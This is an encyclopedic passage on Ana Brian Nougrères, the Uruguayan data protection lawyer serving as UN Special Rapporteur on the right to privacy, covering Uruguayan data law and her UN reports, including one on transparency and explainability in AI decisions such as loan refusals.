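# Ana Brian Nougrères: Uruguayan data protection jurist and UN Special Rapporteur on the right to privacy

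## Legal career in Uruguay and appointment to the UN post, to 2021

Ana Brian Nougrères is a Uruguayan lawyer and law teacher who has been the United Nations Special Rapporteur on the right to privacy since 1 August 2021. She is the second person to hold the post. She made her career in Montevideo in data protection law, which governs what organisations may do with information about people.

The Human Rights Council, a UN body of 47 member states that meets in Geneva, appoints special rapporteurs. Each is an independent, unpaid expert who examines one human rights subject or one country and reports to the Council.

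In data protection law, personal data are information about an identified or identifiable person. *Los datos personales y su protección*, a Government of Uruguay leaflet for the public, gives examples such as a name, a telephone number, a fingerprint, a student number, a photograph and DNA. The data subject is the person the data are about, and the controller is the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data.

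In a 2021 case, the Banco de Previsión Social, Uruguay's social security institution, consulted the national data protection regulator about installing three cameras in each of the ambulances and vans that carried its patients. According to the regulator's annual report, URCDP's *Memoria Anual 2021* (2023), the patients were the data subjects. The Banco was the controller because it decided the purpose, content and use of the footage, even though other institutions shared the transport service. Because the footage would contain health data, the regulator said the cameras could record people getting in and out but not the journey. It also found that three cameras on top of a tracking system went further than the purpose required.

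### Practice, Parliament and teaching

Brian Nougrères practised law from the mid-1980s until 2024. A conference's speaker profile, *Ana Brian Nougrères*, dates her practice from 1986, while other accounts say 1985, possibly because one date is when she qualified and the other is when she started work. Her degree, university and year of graduation do not appear in the profile or in the press release announcing her UN appointment, *Designación de la Dra. Ana Brian Nougreres como Relatora Especial* (2021), from Uruguay's foreign ministry (Ministerio de Relaciones Exteriores). Both call her "Dr." or "Dra.", but Uruguayans customarily address lawyers that way, so the title does not show that she has a research doctorate.

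From 1992 to 2019 she also advised members of both houses of Parliament. She has taught law, data protection and information technology at the law school of the Universidad de la República, the country's main public university, since 2000. In 2014 she began teaching a similar course at the engineering school of the private Universidad de Montevideo.

### The law she worked with

When she began her career, Uruguay had no general data protection statute. Parliament took a narrow first step with *Ley Nº 17.838* (2004), which regulated personal data in commercial reports, the kind of file a lender consults before granting credit. The law also provided for habeas data, a court action that lets people find out what a database holds about them and have it corrected.

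A general law followed four years later. According to the conference paper *La protección de datos en Uruguay*, AGESIC, the government's agency for electronic government, produced the preliminary draft, and the bill reached Parliament on 16 September 2007. Brian Nougrères was advising legislators at the time, but this does not show that she drafted any of the bill.

Law 18.331 appeared in the official gazette on 18 August 2008. Article 1 of the Uruguayan Parliament's *Ley Nº 18.331* (2008) calls data protection a right inherent in the human person and therefore places it under article 72 of the Constitution. The Constitution's list of rights does not mention data protection, but article 72 also protects unlisted rights that are inherent in human personality. Parliament could thus give data protection constitutional standing without amending the Constitution.

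The Government of Uruguay's *Ley 18.331* (2021) also defines personal data broadly, covering information about legal persons, such as companies, as well as human beings. It classes data on racial and ethnic origin, political preferences, religious or moral convictions, trade union membership, health and sex life as sensitive. Article 18, which the regulator applied in the ambulance case, requires the patient's express written consent for sensitive data, so a sign announcing the cameras is not enough.

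Uruguay's data protection regulator is the Unidad Reguladora y de Control de Datos Personales (URCDP). It advises the public and organisations, registers databases, carries out inspections and imposes sanctions. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2024), it is an autonomous entity of AGESIC. This position is awkward, however autonomous the URCDP's decisions are, because it supervises the state's databases and AGESIC's job is to promote digital government.

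In August 2012 the European Commission found that Uruguay protects personal data adequately, so organisations in the European Union can send personal data there without arranging special safeguards for each transfer. Until then, Argentina had been the only Latin American country with such a finding. Convention 108, the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty, took effect for Uruguay on 1 August 2013 and, as URCDP notes, made it the first non-European party. Uruguay signed the modernised version, Convention 108+, on the day it opened for signature in October 2018. On 16 April 2021, three months before Brian Nougrères's appointment, it became the first country in Latin America to bring that version into its own law.

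### Her writing up to 2021

Much of her early published work covers these developments as they happened. Between 2005 and 2009 she wrote a series of reports on the meetings of the Ibero-American Data Protection Network, a forum of data protection authorities from Latin America, Spain and Portugal, for a Montevideo yearbook of information technology law. She later made the region the subject of her first UN report, in 2022. In 2007 a Colombian law journal published her account of the Uruguayan system. She dates her book *Protección de datos personales en Uruguay*, published in Montevideo, to 2009, though some lists of her works give 2007.

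By 2016 she held that Latin American countries had long treated privacy as a fundamental right without passing data protection laws. In her account, a series of them then passed such laws on the European model, from Argentina in 2000 to the Dominican Republic in 2013, and the Ibero-American network, guided by Spain and Portugal, was an important influence. She thought Uruguay could lead the others because of the Commission's finding and the country's accession to Convention 108. Both are good evidence that Uruguay's rules meet a European standard on paper, but weaker evidence of how the rules work in practice.

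She divided enforcement into public education, penalties and cooperation between countries. The penalties she described ranged from warnings and fines to the closure of a database, in addition to civil and criminal proceedings. She also noted that Uruguayan law has no exact counterpart to the European "controller". The law refers to the database's owner and the person responsible for it, and both do what a controller does.

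Her later works deal with the duties of organisations that hold data. The Council of Europe's *Ana Brian Nougrères to meet the Committee of Convention 108* (2021) gives her latest book as *The Uruguayan law system facing security breaches*, published that year by the Spanish publisher La Ley. Lists of her works also include *Uruguay y la protección de datos personales* (2020) and a 2021 text on the data protection officer, who oversees an organisation's compliance from within. Both of the 2021 subjects were topical in Uruguay, where a decree of February 2020 had set out the details of a recent reform and officials at the regulator were stressing the need for clear rules on reporting security incidents. According to DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Uruguay*, the organisations that must now appoint an officer are every public body, every company partly owned by the state, and any private company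 that handles sensitive data as a core activity or processes the data of more than 35,000 people.

### The UN post

Privacy was part of international human rights law for decades before the UN had an expert on it. Article 12 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights rules out arbitrary interference with a person's privacy, family, home or correspondence. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights repeats the rule and binds the states that have ratified the covenant. Surveillance prompted the new post. In a 2013 resolution on privacy in the digital age, the General Assembly expressed concern about the interception of communications, and it adopted a second resolution in 2014. On 26 March 2015 the Human Rights Council created the post of Special Rapporteur on the right to privacy through resolution 28/16.

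Privacy International's *How To Talk About the Right to Privacy at the UN* (2017), a guide for campaigners, describes the Special Rapporteur's job. The Rapporteur gathers information, reports on alleged violations anywhere in the world, promotes good practice and makes recommendations, with particular attention to new technologies. Each year the Rapporteur reports to the Council and to the General Assembly, usually on a theme of their own choosing. The Rapporteur can also issue press statements, write to governments about particular cases and visit countries to establish facts.

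Northeastern University School of Law's *Special Rapporteur on the right to privacy* describes the procedure for the letters. Anyone may submit a complaint. The Special Rapporteur checks that it falls within the mandate, tries to verify it, and then raises it with the state concerned. If the harm has already happened or is part of a general pattern, the Special Rapporteur sends an allegation letter asking the state for clarification. If delay could lead to grave harm, the Special Rapporteur sends an urgent appeal. Periodic public reports summarize the correspondence and any reply.

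None of this binds a government. In a press release quoted by the American Society of International Law, the Council "called on all countries to support this new mandate". States were to answer the Special Rapporteur's letters promptly, "consider favourably" requests for visits, and "consider implementing" the recommendations. A government that ignores a letter faces no penalty beyond publicity. Visits require the host's agreement, although more than 100 countries have issued standing invitations to all the Council's thematic experts. Unlike a national regulator such as URCDP, the Special Rapporteur cannot inspect or fine companies.

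The post also carries no salary. The International Commission of Jurists (ICJ 2015) warned prospective candidates that they would receive only travel expenses and a daily allowance for work that takes a substantial amount of time and requires readiness to respond to urgent situations. Most holders therefore need another source of income. Brian Nougrères kept up her practice for her first three years in office. During that time, the legal information service DataGuidance published an article on a 2022 reform of Uruguayan data protection law by her and colleagues at her firm, Estudio Jurídico Brian y Asociados.

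A term lasts three years, and the Council can renew it once, so two full terms from August 2021 would end in 2027. The post itself also needs renewing. Member states last did this during her tenure, on 3 April 2024, in a resolution adopted without a vote (UN Human Rights Council, *Mandate of Special Rapporteur on the Right to Privacy*, 2024).

Her predecessor, Joseph Cannataci of Malta, held the post from 2015 to 2021. He was a professor of information policy and technology law at the University of Groningen and, according to EPIC's *UN Appoints Special Rapporteur on Right to Privacy* (2015), had advised the Council of Europe, the European Commission and UNESCO.

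### The 2021 selection

Candidates for these posts apply as individuals. A panel of five diplomats, the Consultative Group, draws up a ranked list, and the Council's President proposes a name for the Council to approve. A President who departs from the panel's order must justify doing so, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Human Rights Council Secretariat Issues Call for Applications* (2026), on a later vacancy. The President departed from that order in the first privacy appointment. The 2015 panel put Katrin Nyman-Metcalf of Estonia first, but the President recommended the second-ranked candidate after concerns about whether Nyman-Metcalf was the best qualified for the post, as Carson reported in *UN To Announce Rapporteur for Privacy Tomorrow, and It's A Surprise Twist*.

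Applications for the 2021 vacancy closed on 13 April. The Association for Progressive Communications, a network of civil society groups, urged qualified people to apply and asked for a transparent process. It wanted someone independent and experienced who could also address how privacy violations affect women and men differently. An agenda document of the UN Human Rights Council lists four members of that year's panel, from Chad, Malaysia, El Salvador and Canada, with the Eastern European seat still to be filled. Under the Council's rules, nobody should lobby panel members about a candidate, and any member who is approached must tell the others.

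On 14 July 2021, during its 47th session, the Human Rights Council appointed Brian Nougrères by acclamation, that is, without a vote, so there is no count of members' support. The Ministerio de Relaciones Exteriores reported that she was chosen from 17 candidates of all nationalities and cited her long record in information technology law and data protection. The ministry did not give her place in the panel's ranking or the panel's reasons, so it is unclear how much weight the panel gave to that record. The Universal Rights Group's *Report on the 47th session of the Human Rights Council* lists her among seven new experts.

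The UN created the post in response to surveillance by states, while her own work concerned the ordinary handling of personal data by companies and public offices, and the rules and regulators that govern it. The two fields overlap, as her first engagements in office show. That autumn she spoke in Uruguay at the regulator's annual event on current challenges for data protection. According to URCDP's summary, her subjects included mass video surveillance, the use of artificial intelligence to make decisions, and the older problem of managing files. On 17 November 2021 she was due to exchange views with the committee that oversees Convention 108.

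## Reports on common data protection principles, 2022 to 2024

Brian Nougrères set out her priorities on 10 March 2022, at her first dialogue with the Human Rights Council. She told members that personal data cross borders on the internet, so countries had to cooperate and bring their rules closer together. She wanted countries to start by agreeing on a set of principles, such as consent and proportionality. She also asked what would happen to the health data collected during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to UN Geneva's meeting summary, *Human Rights Council Discusses the Right to Privacy* (2022). Her next two reports, both completed that year, dealt with the principles and the pandemic data.

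### Ibero-America as a model

In the report she presented that day, *Privacy and personal data protection in Ibero-America: A step towards globalization?* (2022), she offered her own region as an example of how countries can reach agreement. She told the Council only that the region's approach could possibly become a step towards worldwide harmonisation.

The Ibero-American Data Protection Network (RIPD, its Spanish initials) grew out of a meeting of 14 countries in La Antigua, Guatemala, in June 2003. According to RIPD (2017), the region's heads of state and government backed the network at their summit in Bolivia that November. In 2016 they asked it for a proposal on cooperation in data protection, and in June 2017 the network approved its *Estándares de Protección de Datos Personales para los Estados Iberoamericanos* (2017). These Standards are a non-binding model for national laws. They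 cover data about human beings but let each country protect data about companies too, as Uruguay does.

In May 2026 the Network adopted an updated version, also non-binding, which adds guidelines on artificial intelligence and more measures to protect minors. It also recommends that national laws apply to organisations abroad that offer goods or services to people in the region or monitor their behaviour, according to the Argentine law firm Marval's *RIPD Advances Regional Data Privacy Agenda* (2026).

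Brian Nougrères traced the region's European-style laws to three political declarations, two from 2003 and one from 2004. She said these laws are meant to protect fundamental rights while letting goods, services, people and capital move freely. According to Digital Watch's *Interactive dialogue with Special Rapporteur on the Right to Privacy* (2022), she saw two decades of cooperation with the European Union as a way to work towards integration that respects the diversity of peoples.

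The region's experience shows that countries can converge without a binding treaty. It is weaker evidence that the whole world could do the same, because these countries were following Europe's model, and easier access to European data gave them a commercial reason to do so. That access may matter less to a country with a large market and its own approach to privacy.

In the Council, speakers welcomed efforts to harmonise with the European model, and some thought other countries could adopt more of its standards. Others were more worried about spyware and the misuse of surveillance technology.

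The sharpest criticism came from civil society. APC's *49th session of the Human Rights Council (28 February–1 April 2022)* (2022), a joint statement with the Latin American groups Derechos Digitales and Intervozes, agreed that harmonisation was important but said the region's existing laws and institutions did not protect people effectively. It said that surveillance measures there routinely ignored necessity and proportionality, and that public bodies bought facial recognition systems with little regard for personal data. ICJ encouraged Brian Nougrères to add an assessment of current practice to her map of legislation, and asked what she could do to make national supervisors more independent and effective.

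She had already conceded part of this in her opening speech, when she said that legal provisions are not enough and that rights must exist in reality. In her closing remarks she said that privacy rights work through administrative action, an authority accountable for dealing with breaches, and recourse to the courts. This was a reasonable account of what a country needs, but she did not say how many Latin American countries have it. Sanz Salguero (2025), in *Derecho fundamental a la protección de los datos personales en América Latina*, finds that data protection is a fundamental right across the region but that the legislation is uneven.

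She has also made the regional argument outside the UN, in research and at conferences. She co-wrote *Towards a Latin American Model of Adequacy for the International Transfer of Personal Data*, which won a 2023 award for papers useful to policymakers from the Future of Privacy Forum, a research group in Washington. "Adequacy" refers to findings like the European Commission's on Uruguay. Without shared criteria, two governments can examine the same foreign law and reach opposite conclusions.

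She is a regular speaker at CPDP LatAm, the Latin American counterpart of a Brussels conference on privacy and data protection. Her subjects included artificial intelligence in 2022 and data transfers within Latin America in 2023. She gave keynotes on Latin America and the G20 in 2024 and on people's control over information about themselves in 2025.

### Ten principles in seven documents

Her second report, *Principles underpinning privacy and the protection of personal data* (2022), went to the General Assembly and extended the comparison beyond Ibero-America. She compared seven documents:

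- the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law
- Convention 108+, the modernised Council of Europe treaty
- the 1990 UN Guidelines, which the General Assembly adopted for computerised files of personal data
- the Ibero-American Standards
- the privacy guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries
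- the Privacy Framework of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of Pacific Rim economies
- the updated privacy principles of the Organization of American States (OAS)

The GDPR is binding law and Convention 108+ is a treaty, while the other five are guidance. For each principle, Brian Nougrères recorded which article of each document contains it, even where the document uses another name. She arrived at ten:

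- **Legality:** the controller needs a ground that the law accepts, such as consent, a contract or a legal duty.
- **Consent:** people must agree freely, specifically, unequivocally and with enough information, before the processing starts, and may withdraw their agreement.
- **Transparency:** the controller tells people who it is, what it will do with their data and what rights they have.
- **Purpose:** the controller uses data only for the explicit and legitimate purpose it set when it collected them.
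- **Fairness:** the controller does not deceive people and keeps to the terms on which it obtained their data.
- **Proportionality:** among the ways of achieving the purpose, the controller chooses the one that intrudes least on privacy.
- **Minimisation:** the controller handles no more data than the purpose requires.
- **Quality:** the controller keeps data accurate, complete and up to date.
- **Responsibility:** the controller takes steps to comply and can demonstrate that it has done so.
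- **Security:** the controller protects data against loss, alteration and unauthorised access.

Suppose a pharmacy offers a loyalty card that gives customers a discount. Under the transparency principle, the sign-up form must explain who will hold the data and why. Because the purpose is the discount, the pharmacy cannot later give an insurer a list of the medicines a customer has bought, unless the customer agrees or the law provides another ground. Minimisation limits what the pharmacy collects. If the discount depends on total spending, the pharmacy needs the amounts but not the name of each medicine, which could reveal an illness. When a customer gives up the card, the purpose has ended, and the pharmacy must stop using the data unless the law gives it another reason to keep them. Under the principle of responsibility, the pharmacy must be able to prove that it has met these requirements.

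All seven documents limit the purposes for which an organisation may use data and require security measures. All except the 1990 UN Guidelines also allow consent as a general ground for using data and provide for transparency. Brian Nougrères proposed a new text for the Guidelines in *Proposal for the updating of General Assembly resolution 45/95* (2024).

By her count, five of the documents would require the pharmacy to notify the regulator if a thief copied its records, but only four would require it to notify the customers as well. Only the GDPR would require it to say how long it keeps the data. Three documents clearly list the controller's own "legitimate interest" as a ground for using data without consent, which could matter a great deal to a pharmacy that wants to study its customers' habits.

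She also tends to interpret the documents as agreeing. For example, the OECD guidelines do not explicitly require a purpose to be legitimate, but she suggests that this may be a drafting matter or that the requirement is implicit. Lawyers often read texts this way, but it makes the documents seem more alike than their wording suggests. The seven documents are also not independent, since the Ibero-American rules draw on European ones. Even so, her comparison gives negotiators a useful list of points they need not argue from scratch.

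She wrote at the start of the report that recognising rights in law must come with effective guarantees, and she did not claim that agreement on wording would be enough. In her conclusion, she said only that the common elements "could serve as a basis" for a global consensus. In its 2022 resolution *The right to privacy in the digital age*, the UN General Assembly took note of the Special Rapporteur's reports, a standard formula that neither endorses nor rejects them.

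### Data left over from the pandemic

The COVID-19 report applied three of these ideas to governments: limits on purpose, deletion once the purpose has ended, and proof of compliance. In 2020, her predecessor, Cannataci, had made a preliminary evaluation of the pandemic's effects on privacy in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on the right to privacy*. Brian Nougrères asked what had happened to the data since. She finished the report in December 2022 and presented it to the Council on 14 March 2023.

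She sent a questionnaire to 186 countries and received 18 replies, according to the Canadian compliance publisher First Reference. The governments that replied may well be more careful than those that did not. Her analysis covered the privacy policies and terms of use of pandemic apps and websites from public bodies in 20 countries on five continents.

All 20 bodies stated a limited purpose for the data. Fourteen said they would delete the data afterwards, two said they would either delete or anonymise them, and four promised neither. Eleven mentioned accountability in their policies, but only three committed to measures for carrying out the deletion. Only one had a procedure for proving that it had deleted or anonymised the data, and none planned to use an outside auditor.

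The perfect score on purpose reflects what the 20 public bodies promised in their privacy policies, so it does not show that they all kept to those purposes. Research on Latin America gives reason to doubt that they did. In a submission to the UN human rights office, Derechos Digitales (2022) described pandemic apps in the region that collected more data than they needed, including people's real-time location, and reported data breaches in Argentina, Bolivia and Brazil. The finding about proof is more reliable because, although some bodies may have checked their deletions privately, citizens cannot use an unpublished procedure.

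Brian Nougrères called for "less rhetoric and more action". In practice she asked states to do the following, as Brian Nougrères later summarised it:

- comply in fact with the limits on purpose and the duty to delete
- set up a system for managing risks before they begin to design an app
- keep evidence of compliance that regulators and the public can easily check
- give citizens a simple way to verify, at any time, that a public body is keeping its promises

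Speakers in the Council largely agreed with her. They said that states should delete or anonymise data they no longer need and that a health crisis must not become a pretext for mass surveillance, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Holds Interactive Dialogue with the Special Rapporteur on Torture* (2023), which also covers the privacy debate.

Some states asked for practical examples. In *UN HRC52* (2023), the UK government said that its law already implemented Brian Nougrères's principles and asked for more examples of good practice in accountability. Latvia's ambassador, Hasans, speaking for the Nordic and Baltic states in *Interactive dialogue with the Special Rapporteur on the right to privacy* (2023), asked for good examples of risk management. Hasans also reminded her that her mandate includes spelling out the responsibilities of private companies, which a study of public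 bodies could not do.

### Routes to redress

In January 2024 she reported on the legal safeguards available to people when an organisation misuses their data. She compared the laws of five countries and described how a complaint moves from the organisation to the regulator and the courts.

The pharmacy customer in the earlier example, who has given up the card and wants the purchase records erased, first asks the pharmacy. Depending on the country, the law may set a deadline for the answer, make the request free, let a representative submit it, and require the pharmacy, if it refuses, to say where the customer can complain. The customer can then go to the data protection regulator. Some of the laws set time limits for the regulator's procedure or let the regulator refer the dispute to mediation or a similar process. All five provide for administrative measures to protect the right, including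 some meant to stop the infringement or prevent it from happening again.

Some laws let the customer challenge the regulator's decision in court, and some let the customer go straight to court. All five deal with redress for damage, in varying detail. Brian Nougrères favoured letting people go to court without first exhausting the administrative route. This would matter most where a regulator is slow or lacks independence, although a lawsuit can cost far more than a complaint.

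She recommended that states update their laws to provide accessible remedies, including compensation, and consider adopting stronger guarantees from other countries. She also asked them to teach people about their rights at all levels of education.

Thirty-five delegations spoke when she presented the report in March 2024, according to *Interactive Dialogue with the Special Rapporteur on the right to privacy* (2024), a summary by the Geneva Centre, a human rights organisation. Latvia, again speaking for the Nordic and Baltic countries, called accessible remedies essential, and Brazil stressed the duties of businesses. Several governments described their own laws and awareness campaigns. Most of the non-governmental organisations pressed for immediate action, and they raised the issue of mass surveillance and its effects on marginalised groups.

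Brian Nougrères told the Council that organisations often disregard rights that the law recognises, and that existing protections around the world need auditing and testing. Testing them would require figures on how many complaints succeed, how long they take and how much compensation people receive, which a comparison of statutes cannot provide. Such work has begun in Ibero-America, the region she started from. *Actualización de los estándares de protección de datos de la Red Iberoamericana* (Remolina Angarita, 2026), a study on revising the Ibero-American Standards, compares the region's laws and includes an annex on how to establish whether they are effective.

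## The 2023 report on transparency and explainability in artificial intelligence

In 2022, Brian Nougrères drew ten principles from data protection texts, including transparency. In her next report to the General Assembly, dated 30 August 2023, she applied transparency to artificial intelligence (AI) and added a newer principle, explainability. The report, *Principles of transparency and explainability in the processing of personal data* (Brian Nougrères, 2023), extends transparency to include telling people, where applicable, that an AI system is involved. Explainability is the duty to give people the reasons and logic behind an AI-based decision about them. The two overlap because she lists some information about a system's logic under both, but transparency mostly applies before or during the processing, and explainability mostly applies after a decision.

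### AI as a use of personal data

Experts do not agree on a definition of AI, and Brian Nougrères does not offer one. She quotes a textbook classification that ranges from systems that think like humans to systems that act rationally. She writes that all of them process information, including personal data, to produce results. If so, data protection law already covers AI, even in a country with no AI statute. Her claim about personal data holds for the systems that most concern her, which judge people's work, credit or conduct, but it is too broad for all AI, since a program that forecasts river levels may need no data about anyone.

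Suppose that Lucía, a self-employed courier in Montevideo, applies to a finance company for a loan to buy a van. The company's software scores her as likely to default, and she receives a one-line refusal. Brian Nougrères, quoting a Colombian study of automated investment advice, places the risks at three points:

- **Input:** the data may be partial, manipulated, out of date or irrelevant. Lucía's file may still show a debt that she has paid.
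- **Algorithm:** the programming may contain a bias or an error. The developers may have treated uneven monthly income as a warning sign, which would count against almost anyone who is self-employed.
- **Output:** the program may respond imprecisely to the data it receives, for instance by giving Lucía a confident score when it has very little information about her.

In all three cases she would get the same one-line refusal.

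### What people should know beforehand

Brian Nougrères adds requirements for AI, drawn from several European bodies, to the general duty of transparency she described a year earlier. People should know when they are dealing with a machine, what the system can and cannot do, and how accurate its operators expect it to be. They should also know when an organisation uses their data to train a system.

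The most concrete list she quotes comes from Spain's data protection agency. It includes the age of the data, the weight of each item in the decision, the quality of the training data, the system's error rates, any audits, and whether a qualified person supervises the results. The agency also warns that technical detail about an algorithm can confuse or tire people.

She also relies on two documents that the Ibero-American Data Protection Network published in 2019. In the first, the Network advises developers to assess the effects on privacy, build safeguards into the design, check the quality of the data and use anonymisation tools. In the second, which covers AI projects in more detail, it asks controllers to tell people expressly that they will automate the processing, and to keep them informed about how automated decisions can affect them and how to ask for human intervention. A controller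 that obtains data from another organisation should confirm that the organisation told people about the planned use of AI. The Network suggests explaining this with videos, cartoons and standard icons.

### Explanation as a condition of due process

Her central argument is that people in Lucía's position cannot effectively use their right to object to a refusal without an explanation. Lucía cannot show what is wrong with the decision unless she knows which data the lender used and how it got from those data to a refusal. Brian Nougrères therefore treats explanation as part of due process and describes the information as evidence of possible inaccuracies or injustices.

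This is a good argument that explanation is necessary, but an explanation alone does not overturn a decision. If the lender had a lawful reason to refuse, Lucía only learns from the explanation what she might change before she applies again. If the lender made a mistake, she still needs someone with the power to correct it. Brian Nougrères partly covers this by citing a 2020 resolution in which the Global Privacy Assembly, an international forum of data protection authorities, asks organisations to name an accountable person who can have a decision reviewed.

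Brian Nougrères draws her account of what an explanation should contain from Nelson Remolina Angarita, the Colombian jurist who later studied the revision of the Ibero-American Standards. He holds that it should at least be clear, simple, complete, truthful and easily understood by whoever asks for it. The person needs the logic or method behind the decision as well as a list of the data that went into it. Remolina Angarita considers this difficult but achievable if organisations are willing. Brian Nougrères adopts his standard in her own conclusions, where she repeats his adjectives.

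She also summarises four principles from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its results or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended audience can understand the explanation.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the technical account is rigorous, correct and comprehensive.
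- **Knowledge limits:** the operator makes clear that the system is fallible and works only within certain limits.

Her four recommendations to states are more general. She says states should promote transparency in AI, write explainability into their laws, encourage ethical practices, and teach people enough about AI to demand respect for their rights. She calls for new law only in the second recommendation, and does not propose a text for it.

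### The refused loan under three laws

Uruguay already had rules on both principles. Under article 13 of Law 18.331, the finance company must tell Lucía the following before it collects her data:

- why it wants the data and who may receive them
- that the database exists, and who is responsible for it and at what address
- which questions she must answer, and what follows if she refuses or gives wrong information
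- her rights to see and correct the data and to challenge assessments of her
- whether the data will go abroad
- for an automated assessment, the criteria, the processes and the technology or program

If the company gets her data from someone else, such as a credit bureau, it has five working days to supply this information after receiving a request.

Parliament added the last item on the list in Law 20.075 of October 2022, whose text is on the website of the Presidencia de la República, Uruguay's presidency. Until the end of that year, people could learn the criteria only after contesting a decision, according to the law firm Andersen's *Modificaciones a la Ley de Protección de Datos Personales*. The regulator, URCDP, said the reform was meant to make processing more transparent, especially where algorithms help to make decisions, as DataGuidance's *Uruguay* reported. The law also lets URCDP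 set criteria and procedures for automated assessments. Brian Nougrères describes the amended rule but gives only the original law's date, and paragraph 47 of the English text misprints that law's number as 18831.

Article 16 of the Government of Uruguay's *Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2008) applies after the refusal. It gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions with legal effects based on an automated evaluation of, for example, their credit or reliability. Lucía may contest such a decision and obtain information about the criteria and program used.

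Brian Nougrères quotes this article without its middle paragraph, which contains the right to contest and the condition that automated processing must be the only basis for the decision. If an employee of the finance company looked at Lucía's score before signing the refusal, the company could argue that she has no right to the information under article 16.

Lucía would still have two other rights, neither of which depends on how the company made its decision. Article 14 entitles her to everything the company holds about her, within five working days and in language an average person can understand. If the file shows the debt she has already paid, article 15 gives the company five working days to correct it or explain why it will not. These rights would help her more with a wrong entry than with a biased formula, because the formula is not information about her.

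The rules that Brian Nougrères cites from Colombia and Ecuador would give Lucía different rights:

| Country | Before the decision | After a refusal | Decisions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uruguay | Criteria, processes and program | Criteria and program, with a right to contest | Those with automated processing as their only basis |
| Colombia | Brian Nougrères cites no specific rule | The objective reasons, in writing, if the applicant asks | Any refusal of a loan application |
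| Ecuador | Notice of automated assessments, and of the right not to be subject to purely automated decisions | A reasoned explanation, the criteria, and the types and sources of data, with a right to contest | Wholly or partly automated decisions that have legal effects or violate rights |

Ecuador's law comes closest to Remolina Angarita's standard and also applies when an employee signs the refusal. Colombia's rule requires less detail, but a lender cannot avoid it by adding a human step. Uruguay's law gives the applicant the most information in advance.

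Brian Nougrères does not mention that article 3 of Uruguay's law excludes databases for public security, defence and the investigation of crime. Someone whom police software marks as a risk therefore could not use articles 13 and 16, although the consequences could be much worse than losing a loan.

### How workable the standard is

It is hard to make an explanation both "complete" and "simple". A scoring program may use hundreds of pieces of information, some of which matter only in combination, and a full list of them would be of no use to Lucía. Telling her that her income is too low would be simple, but it could leave out the old debt that decided the outcome.

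Brian Nougrères quotes sources that recognise such difficulties. The European Commission's expert group on AI warns that making a system easier to explain may make it less accurate, and vice versa. Ignacio Gavilán, whose 2022 article on explaining algorithms she cites, sees deep technical difficulties and expects much of the solution to come from redesigned or new algorithms. His view is hard to reconcile with Remolina Angarita's confidence that willingness is enough. Remolina Angarita is probably right about a formula that adds up a dozen weighted factors. But a lender that uses a large neural network, whose results come from very many small calculations, may be willing to explain a refusal and still not know the reason for it. Brian Nougrères does not discuss whether lenders should give up some accuracy in such cases, or avoid systems that they cannot explain.

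The Ibero-American Network offers a way to reconcile the two words. It asks for a plain-language explanation of the basics of how the model works, including the weights and correlations of the data, but does not require a full explanation or a copy of the algorithm. An explanation would then be "complete" if the lender left out no reason that mattered, which is more reasonable than requiring an account of every calculation.

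Truthfulness is a harder problem because Lucía cannot check it. Gavilán wants an explanation to convince the user and to reflect the system's reasoning accurately, but a text can be convincing without being accurate. If a lender used one program to score applicants and a language model to write the letters, the letters might be clear and plausible and still give the wrong reasons. The lender, a regulator or an auditor could test them, for example by removing the old debt from Lucía's file and running the scoring program again to see whether the result changes, but Lucía could not. Meeting the standard therefore requires someone to inspect the systems, which Brian Nougrères's recommendations to states do not include.

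### What the report leaves out

Brian Nougrères published the report nine months after the release of ChatGPT, but she does not discuss generative models, which produce text, images or other material. These models raise further questions about personal data, such as whether developers may train them on what people have posted online, and what people can do when a chatbot invents facts about them. She comes closest when she quotes European regulators, who want people to know when their data are used for training. She also does not discuss the loss of human control over AI, but she does present human intervention as a safeguard in individual decisions.

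Much of the report is a compilation of statements by European bodies, UNESCO (the UN's education, science and culture agency) and the Ibero-American Network. Governments may find it easier to accept principles that they or their regulators have already endorsed, but Brian Nougrères rarely comments on where her sources disagree. She cites laws from five countries (Ecuador, Peru, São Tomé and Príncipe, Uruguay and Colombia) but no case of a person who asked for an explanation, so the report contains little evidence on whether these laws work. She also leaves out trade secrets, an obvious ground for a company to refuse to give an explanation.

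### Reception and later statements

She presented the report later in 2023 to the Third Committee, the General Assembly's committee for human rights and social questions. The European Union's representative asked which regulatory tool would best ensure that AI respects human rights. Brazil and Austria stressed human oversight, and Luxembourg wanted information in simple language that everyone can understand. According to the United Nations' *Third Committee Underscores Need for Legally Binding Tool*, a summary of the day's meetings, Brian Nougrères replied that all speakers agreed AI has inherent risks, and said that reducing them should not cut innovation short. On how to guarantee human rights, she pointed to existing regulations and education, without choosing a single tool.

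Part of the debate was about surveillance. The United States raised the case of spyware on a Russian journalist's phone, Russia accused Western countries of violating privacy on a large scale, and China accused the United States of cybertheft. Brian Nougrères said that spyware particularly concerned her and that forthcoming reports had to consider it.

In 2024 she published an article on AI in Uruguay, *La Inteligencia Artificial en Uruguay*, in the Spanish journal *La Ley Privacidad*. Her later reports on brain data also deal with AI. In 2026 she took part in a Council of Europe panel on a code of practice for internet transparency.

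Uruguay's government has since used the same pair of principles. Its national AI strategy, the *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, has a heading for transparency and explainability. In separate recommendations, the government links transparency to access to information about how a system operates, and explainability to whether people can understand that information. Brian Nougrères divides the two slightly differently, giving more weight to the reasons for a particular decision. The recommendations draw on UNESCO's work, as she did, so the resemblance does not show that she influenced them.

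### The right to an explanation since 2023

The most important legal development came from a case much like Lucía's. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her credit standing as insufficient. Her score was in fact good, according to the consumer law blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court held that the agency had broken the GDPR by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase Brian Nougrères had quoted in her report. A second Austrian court, responsible for enforcing that decision, asked the EU's Court of Justice what the agency had to do in practice.

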